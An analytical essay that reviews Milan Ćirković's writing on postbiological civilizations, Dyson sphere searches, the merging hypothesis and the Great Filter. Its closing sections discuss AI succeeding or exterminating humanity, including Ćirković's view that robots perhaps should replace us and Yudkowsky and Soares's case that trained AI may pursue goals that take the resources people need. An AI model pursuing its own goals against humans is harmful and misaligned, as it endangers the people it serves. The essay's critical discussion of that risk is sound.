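Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, proposes to fill the gap around individual stars. He accepts Ćirković and Bradbury's argument that computers should run cold but applies it within planetary systems, where machines can cool down by moving away from their star. He predicts "Slysh haloes", sparse swarms of thin panels at about 5 to 28 K, named after Vyacheslav Slysh, who in 1985 proposed searching for cold Dyson spheres. Around a star like the Sun, they would lie about 100 to 3,000 times as far out as Earth does. Garrett's version is more plausible than Ćirković and Bradbury's because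 machines get most of the benefit of the cold just by moving away from their star. It also makes nearby stars sensible targets again.

Garrett also argues that cold machines need not be faint. A colder machine needs a larger radiating surface, but for the same power it gives off as much total heat as a warmer one, at longer wavelengths. He estimates that existing surveys for dust around nearby stars could reveal a halo giving off 7 × 10¹⁹ watts at a distance of 33 light years. That is about 3.5 million times humanity's power use, but one five-millionth of the Sun's output. With panels as light as a solar sail, the halo would need about a fifth of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. The surveys covered several hundred stars, but nobody has yet reanalysed them to look for such halos. An astronomer who did would have to distinguish a halo from ordinary dust and background galaxies.

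The other reason is that the searches did not reach far enough. Carrigan and Project Hephaistos could detect Dyson spheres out to about 1,000 light years, but the nearest part of a ring 50,000 light years from the Galactic centre is about 24,000 light years from us. Garrett estimates that the Planck catalogue should include any complete Dyson sphere at 10 K around a Sun-like star within about 8,000 light years, though astronomers may have mistaken it for a cold cloud. Even in the nearest part of the ring, the same sphere would be about nine times too faint for the catalogue.

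### Would an efficient civilization give off much heat?

Ćirković and Bradbury write that compact, efficient civilizations will be "systematically hard to detect from afar", which is hard to reconcile with their view that searches for Dyson spheres and similar projects are the most promising part of SETI.

A more efficient computer performs more operations with each joule, but the joule still ends up as heat. Efficiency therefore makes a civilization fainter only if it does not use the energy it saves for more computing. If old civilizations want as much computing capacity as they can get, as Ćirković and Bradbury suppose, they would presumably use every watt available and be bright in the infrared.

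A civilization could instead make its fuel last by computing slowly. The 1.5-gigawatt computer described earlier would use about 50 billion times less power than the faintest halo that Garrett thinks the surveys could reveal. Such a civilization would also be efficient, but the surveys would not detect it. Ćirković and Bradbury do not say how much power they expect an ATC to use, so a heat search that finds nothing is at most weak evidence against their argument.

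### The edges of galaxies

They say "the true test" of their hypothesis is to look for large-scale engineering at the outskirts of nearby spiral galaxies. None of the searches described above did this. Griffith and Huang and their colleagues measured each galaxy as a whole, so light from the rest of the galaxy would have hidden a small excess at its edge.

Curtis, Wright and colleagues come closest. They recommend the outskirts of old, quiet galaxies as the best places to search because little dust or black-hole light there would confuse the measurement, not because they expect civilizations to prefer them. They analysed the outer part of only one galaxy, the spiral M77. Their "outer" region begins no more than about 7,500 light years from the nucleus, so it includes most of the disc. The fit there allowed for waste heat equal to 10% of the starlight, but the result was statistically consistent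 with zero, and light leaking from the galaxy's bright nucleus could account for it. They also warn that the outer regions of many galaxies are too faint for WISE to measure.

For a 2018 search, Steven Tingay, Chenoa Tremblay and Steve Croft pointed the Murchison Widefield Array, a radio telescope in Western Australia, away from the Galactic centre. This was not the missing test, because they were listening for radio signals, and the 22 known planets in their field are all nearby, not at the edge of the Galaxy.

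In 2021, Wright, Jonathan Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues recommended the opposite, searching the central regions of galaxies. They simulated how a civilization with slow ships of limited range would spread from star to star, and found that settlement advanced fastest near the centre, where the stars are close together. Civilizations that want more stars should be easiest to find there, but Ćirković and Bradbury were considering civilizations that only want colder computers, which might be at the edge.

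The advantage of the centre is greatest while a galaxy is partly settled. Settlement would be quick by astronomical standards, so Curtis, Wright and colleagues think we are unlikely to observe a galaxy at that stage. The centre is also where the glow of hot dust around a black hole can most easily be mistaken for waste heat. An astronomer with good images could test both ideas at once by comparing the centre and the edge of the same galaxy.

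### What silence can show

Ćirković and Bradbury call the failure of radio searches a "clear and testable prediction" of their hypothesis. The prediction has held for two decades, but evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. Let M be the migration hypothesis and E the hypothesis that the Galaxy is empty apart from us. Then

P(silence | M) / P(silence | E) ≈ 1 / 1 = 1.

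We should expect radio silence whether the Galaxy is empty or its civilizations have migrated, so the silence doesn't change the odds between the two. Someone who thought in 2006 that an empty Galaxy was ten times as probable as a migration should still think so.

Silence does count against a third hypothesis, C, that civilizations near us are transmitting. If c is the probability that searches so far would have detected them, then P(silence | C) = 1 − c, and silence favours M over C by a factor of 1 / (1 − c). This factor would be 10 if c were 90%, but only 1.01 if c were 1%.

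The true value of c depends on how common and how powerful the transmitters are, but it is probably small. In 2018 Wright, Shubham Kanodia and Emily Lubar estimated what fraction of the possible range of directions, distances, frequencies and signal types radio astronomers had searched. They compared it to a hot tub or small swimming pool of water out of all Earth's oceans. Unless signals are very common or very strong, the silence so far is weak evidence against conventional SETI.

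Radio searches are also worth continuing because a signal from a nearby civilization would be strong evidence against an empty Galaxy and would count against the claim that nearly all old civilizations have withdrawn to the Galaxy's edge and stopped sending signals. A ring of unexplained heat around the edges of many spiral galaxies would be evidence for that claim.

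## What follows machine civilization, and what Ćirković says of our AI future

Every search described so far assumes that astronomers could tell a civilization's machinery from nature. In his 2018 paper, Ćirković doubts that this will always be possible. Writers on the postbiological future usually treat it as the final stage, whether they expect people to copy their minds into computers or merge with machines. Ćirković asks what comes next and suggests that technology will often merge back into nature.

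### Technology that merges with nature

Ćirković admits that anyone discussing so distant a stage can offer only "radical speculations". He expects the reversal in a broad set of postbiological scenarios, but not all. In these, culture first replaces biology and later rejoins a universe of living and non-living things, until nobody could distinguish its products from the natural environment.

His metaphor for this path is an expanding Klein bottle. A Klein bottle is a closed surface, like a sphere, but it has no separate inside and outside. An ant could walk from any spot on it to the opposite side of that spot, which on a sphere would require making a hole. The metaphor suggests that a civilization could keep moving away from nature and still end up inside it. It illustrates the idea, but it is not a reason to think that civilizations develop this way.

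In a footnote to their 2006 paper, Ćirković and Bradbury had credited Karl Schroeder with a related idea, that cognition might move into the environment. In Schroeder's novel *Permanence*, by contrast, old species lose their intelligence and return to living without technology. Olev Vinn imagines in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?* that an unlimited intellect, with perfect memory and direct communion between minds, would not need technology. An astronomer at another star might see no engineering in any of these cases.

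In *Persistence of Technosignatures*, Ćirković, Vukotić and Stojanović (2019) give examples of what a merged technology might be. One is a huge structure that grows and repairs itself. Another is the black cloud in Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible*, a swarm of tiny machines that has outlived the civilization it came from. They call the idea the "merging hypothesis", credit an anonymous referee with pointing it out, and say nobody can yet quantify it.

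Ćirković's 2026 essay contains a more familiar example, although he uses it to make a different point. The English countryside that Wordsworth loved is an artefact that people made by draining bogs and swamps. Many visitors take it for nature, but a historian or an ecologist would not. Whether technology looks natural therefore depends partly on how much the observer knows, and astronomers know very little about most of the objects they observe.

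### How would anyone find it?

Ćirković and colleagues raise the merging hypothesis at the end of a paper that otherwise assumes the opposite. They were commenting on a formula by Manasvi Lingam and Abraham Loeb, who had compared the chances of detecting technology and detecting simple life. For civilizations that spread to other planets, the ratio of the two chances is roughly

δ = 0.02 × (f / 0.1) × (L / 10,000) × (1 + L / 10,000),

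where f is the fraction of inhabited planets that produce a technological civilization and L is the lifetime of such a civilization in years. If f is 0.1 and L is 10,000 years, δ is 0.04, so simple life is 25 times easier to find. If L is 100,000 years, δ is 2.2 and technology is easier to find. At a million years, δ is about 200.

Ćirković and colleagues add a durability ratio, the time an artefact lasts divided by the lifetime of the civilization that built it. The Great Pyramid's ratio is already 1.65, if ancient Egypt is taken to run from the First Dynasty to the Macedonian conquest. A Dyson sphere might reach 1,000 or more, while a radio beacon would probably stay below 1 because it needs power and maintenance.

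Merging would undermine both calculations. Lingam and Loeb's ratio is useful only if astronomers can tell which kind of sign they have found. A self-repairing structure could outlast any pyramid, but that would not help astronomers who mistook it for a dust cloud or an ordinary biosphere.

*A qualitative classification of extraterrestrial civilizations* (2020) starts from a similar expectation and reaches a very different search strategy. It ranks civilizations by their relationship to their environment:

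- Class 0 uses the environment as it is, as animals generally do.
- Class 1 changes the environment, for example with clothes and buildings.
- Class 2 changes itself to fit the environment.
- Class 3 merges with the environment and turns dead matter into thinking matter.

Astronomers could not distinguish a Class 3 civilization from natural phenomena, so the paper recommends looking for beacons that advanced civilizations have built for younger ones, and for civilizations at about our own level. This strategy is close to the conventional SETI that Ćirković and Bradbury rejected. It also has the weakness they identified, which is that nobody knows whether an old civilization would want to build a beacon.

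Ćirković has continued to favour artefacts. *Alien technology, conjunction and ergodicity* (Ćirković, 2022) discusses 'Oumuamua, an interstellar object that passed through the Solar System in 2017. Loeb had suggested it was a solar sail, a thin sheet pushed along by sunlight. The philosopher Christopher Cowie thought solar sails were a safer guess than Dyson spheres, because any society able to build a Dyson sphere could also build a sail, but not the reverse. Ćirković replies that new technologies displace old ones, so an alien who applied Cowie's reasoning to Earth would wrongly expect more horse chariots than jet aircraft.

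The reply works against solar sails, but it may also count against Dyson spheres. If technology eventually merges with nature, Dyson spheres may be like chariots, which civilizations build for a while and then abandon. Ćirković could answer that an abandoned sphere might remain visible for a billion years after its owners had moved on. But a civilization that wanted to use matter efficiently would have good reason to dismantle its old spheres and reuse the material.

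Even a surviving sphere might go unrecognized. Ćirković quotes the philosopher Lewis White Beck, who predicted in 1971 that we would always be tempted, because of Occam's razor, to explain such an object as natural. Lem similarly argued in his novel *Fiasco* that the more theories astrophysicists have, the harder it becomes to prove that a signal is intentional. Ćirković agrees that this is a problem and wants SETI researchers to develop a method for dealing with it. But Beck and Lem were writing about artefacts that differ from natural objects. Better data might reveal those differences, but it would not help identify an artefact that had none.

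If merged technology and untouched nature look exactly alike, no observation can favour one over the other. In his 2009 review, Ćirković notes that critics reject the "zoo hypothesis", in which powerful civilizations hide from us, because it offers no testable predictions. He also discusses the older idea that civilizations "transcend" into something unrecognizable. He calls it vague and says nobody can tell whether it solves Fermi's paradox. The same complaints apply to the idea that technology merges completely with nature.

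A weaker version of the claim would be testable. Technology can imitate the shape of a natural object, but it still gives off waste heat. If a merged civilization used much of a star's light, astronomers could check whether natural dust explains the infrared spectrum. *A qualitative classification* avoids this test by supposing that a civilization adapted to its surroundings may need little energy. Another possible clue is something resembling life where life could hardly have begun. Either discovery would be ambiguous, but astronomers could investigate it.

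In the 2009 review, Ćirković asks why, if Schroeder's theory is right, nobody sees the engineering works of civilizations that have since disappeared. To explain Fermi's paradox by civilizations merging with nature, he would also have to answer this question about those that built on a large scale before they merged.

### What Fermi's paradox implies for us

Ćirković has long argued that the fate of other civilizations is evidence about our own. *On the Importance of SETI for Transhumanism* (Ćirković, 2003) responds to the economist Robin Hanson, who had introduced the idea of a "Great Filter". Hanson reasoned that at least one step between dead matter and a civilization that visibly spreads through space must be extremely improbable. If that step is in our past, we may have a long future, but if it is still ahead, we will probably fail to take it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that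 finding traces of life on another planet would be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy.

Ćirković rejects this choice between optimism about alien life and optimism about ourselves. He relies on a model by James Annis, in which gamma-ray bursts repeatedly kill off complex life across much of the Galaxy. Each burst might be lethal out to about 46,000 light years, partly because it would destroy planets' ozone layers. Bursts have become rarer over time, so the gaps between them may only recently have become long enough for complex life to produce civilizations. Many civilizations could then be at roughly our stage, and none would have had time to reach us. In that case, no step has to be improbable in itself, and our prospects could still be good.

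This model solves the problem by dropping the assumption that very old civilizations exist, on which the postbiological argument depends. If bursts reset evolution throughout the Galaxy until recently, we can infer little about the average age of civilizations from the average age of Earth-like planets. Ćirković instead describes the present as the start of a race to settle the Galaxy, in which we would learn about our rivals through SETI.

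He also thinks that finding an advanced civilization would be the best antidote to pessimism about our survival, because it would prove that someone had passed the Great Filter. It would prove that survival is possible, but not that it is likely. We would have found that civilization because it survived, and many others might have failed unseen.

In the 2009 review, Ćirković also applies the argument to civilizations that fail. If other civilizations are absent because nearly all of them destroy themselves or become permanent totalitarian states, we will probably do the same. This inference assumes that humanity is typical. In his 2017 paper on human enhancement, he treats that as an open question, along with whether enhancement is a step toward a postbiological civilization and whether we should help to shape that change.

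The silence is also very weak evidence about whether civilizations survive building AI. If every civilization built machines that then killed their makers, those machines could still settle the Galaxy, move to its cold edge or merge with nature, just as machines that had spared their makers could. Even a signal from a machine civilization might not answer the question. It would show that the machines had passed the Great Filter, but their builders might have died long before.

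### Does the next stage end the last one?

Ćirković's answer to this question has changed in emphasis. Ćirković (2021), in *Robot at 100*, marks the centenary of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" and ends with robots replacing humanity. He sees a serious threat that machines will make people irrelevant to the labour market, or "even entirely superfluous". He notes that mammal species typically last only a couple of million years, and argues that if humans become obsolete, our creations can and perhaps should succeed us. He grants that Čapek's robots commit "the ultimate genocide", but finds something hopeful in the ending, where the last human helps them reproduce.

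In his 2026 essay *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković puts much more weight on coexistence. He reviews two critics of transhumanism, Adam Kirsch and Adam Becker. Kirsch compares transhumanists to radical environmentalists who would welcome human extinction, since both imagine a world without us. Ćirković replies that a new form of life does not have to eliminate the old one. Microbes that live without oxygen survived the arrival of microbes that use it, prokaryotes found new habitats after eukaryotes appeared, and birds diversified alongside mammals.

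He blames the same mistake for much of the fear of AI. Many people, he says, hear that AI is the next step in evolution and conclude that it will exterminate us. He calls this "unsupported nonsense" and likens it to crying wolf. He does not promise that humans will last forever in their present form, but he thinks a world without them could still keep their values. *Robot at 100* takes a similar view, as does his 2003 remark that the Galaxy would still fill with life and values if we destroyed ourselves. This is less comforting to anyone who cares about the people now alive as well as their values.

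The biological examples refute the claim that succession always brings extinction, but they are weaker evidence about what will happen to humans, because prokaryotes are an enormous group with many ways of living and humanity is a single species. The other hominins, the species on our side of the split from chimpanzees, are a closer comparison, and all of them are extinct. Dick attributed the success of *Homo sapiens* over them to greater intelligence.

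Ćirković's account of postbiological evolution also makes the examples less relevant. He expects the next stage to be intentional rather than governed by natural selection, and he criticized Schroeder for assuming that future evolution must resemble the past. Eukaryotes could not plan to remove prokaryotes from the planet, but machines that can direct their own evolution could plan to remove us or decide to protect us.

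He finds further support in an essay by Hanson, who argues that human-level AIs would be "literally our descendants", not competing aliens. Hanson says natural selection favours instincts that make us help our descendants, even very strange ones, so fighting them would be an evolutionary mistake. This stretches the idea of descent, because AIs would inherit our culture but not our genes. Nor does natural selection determine what we ought to want. Few people who use contraception consider it a mistake, even though it can leave them with fewer descendants. Even if Hanson is right about how we should treat AIs, his argument gives no assurance that they would treat us well.

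### The argument from goals and power

Ćirković cites *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in his complaint about extermination. Developers train modern AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can't reliably choose what goals the systems end up with. In their view, an AI far more capable than humans would pursue its own goals, and for almost any goal it could use the matter and energy that people need to live. Humans could not stop it. Their argument does not depend on AI being the next step in evolution.

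Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution mainly as an analogy for training. Natural selection favoured people who left more offspring, but it produced people who want many other things and invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce a similar mismatch between what developers reward and what an AI wants. This argument is compatible with everything Ćirković says about prokaryotes.

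Ćirković had encountered an earlier version of this argument in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which he and Bostrom edited in 2008. In a chapter on AI, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI need not hate people to destroy them, because it could use their atoms for something else. Ćirković also co-wrote the 2017 paper on aestivation, which assumes that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, one of the premises Yudkowsky and Soares need.

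Advanced machines could still endanger us under the city-state model, even though Ćirković expects them to lack our drive to expand. A city-state makes intensive use of its home planetary system, and for machines built on Earth that system would be ours. A Dyson sphere inside Earth's orbit could cut off our sunlight even if its builders had no interest in other stars. Humans would be safer if the machines left for somewhere colder, as in the migration hypothesis, although they might use much of the Solar System first.

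A better case for coexistence is that Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a civilization that controlled the rest could leave us our share while giving up almost nothing. It would need to care about us only slightly. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would care even that much unless its developers knew how to make it do so. The disagreement is then about whether developers can give an AI a lasting preference of this kind, which is a question about training that we can't answer from the history of life on Earth.

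Ćirković's own view of risk gives him a reason to take that question seriously. In the 2026 essay he insists that we have no future unless we manage existential risks, and he lists supervolcanoes, pandemics from synthetic biology and runaway climate change as realistic examples. He included the abuse of AI among such risks in 2003 and its misuse in 2009, but both terms suggest people doing harm with AI, not an AI pursuing its own goals. To dismiss the danger of an AI pursuing its own goals, he would need to show that it is very improbable. A 10% chance of extinction would be compatible with all his examples from biology and would still be one of the largest risks humanity faces.
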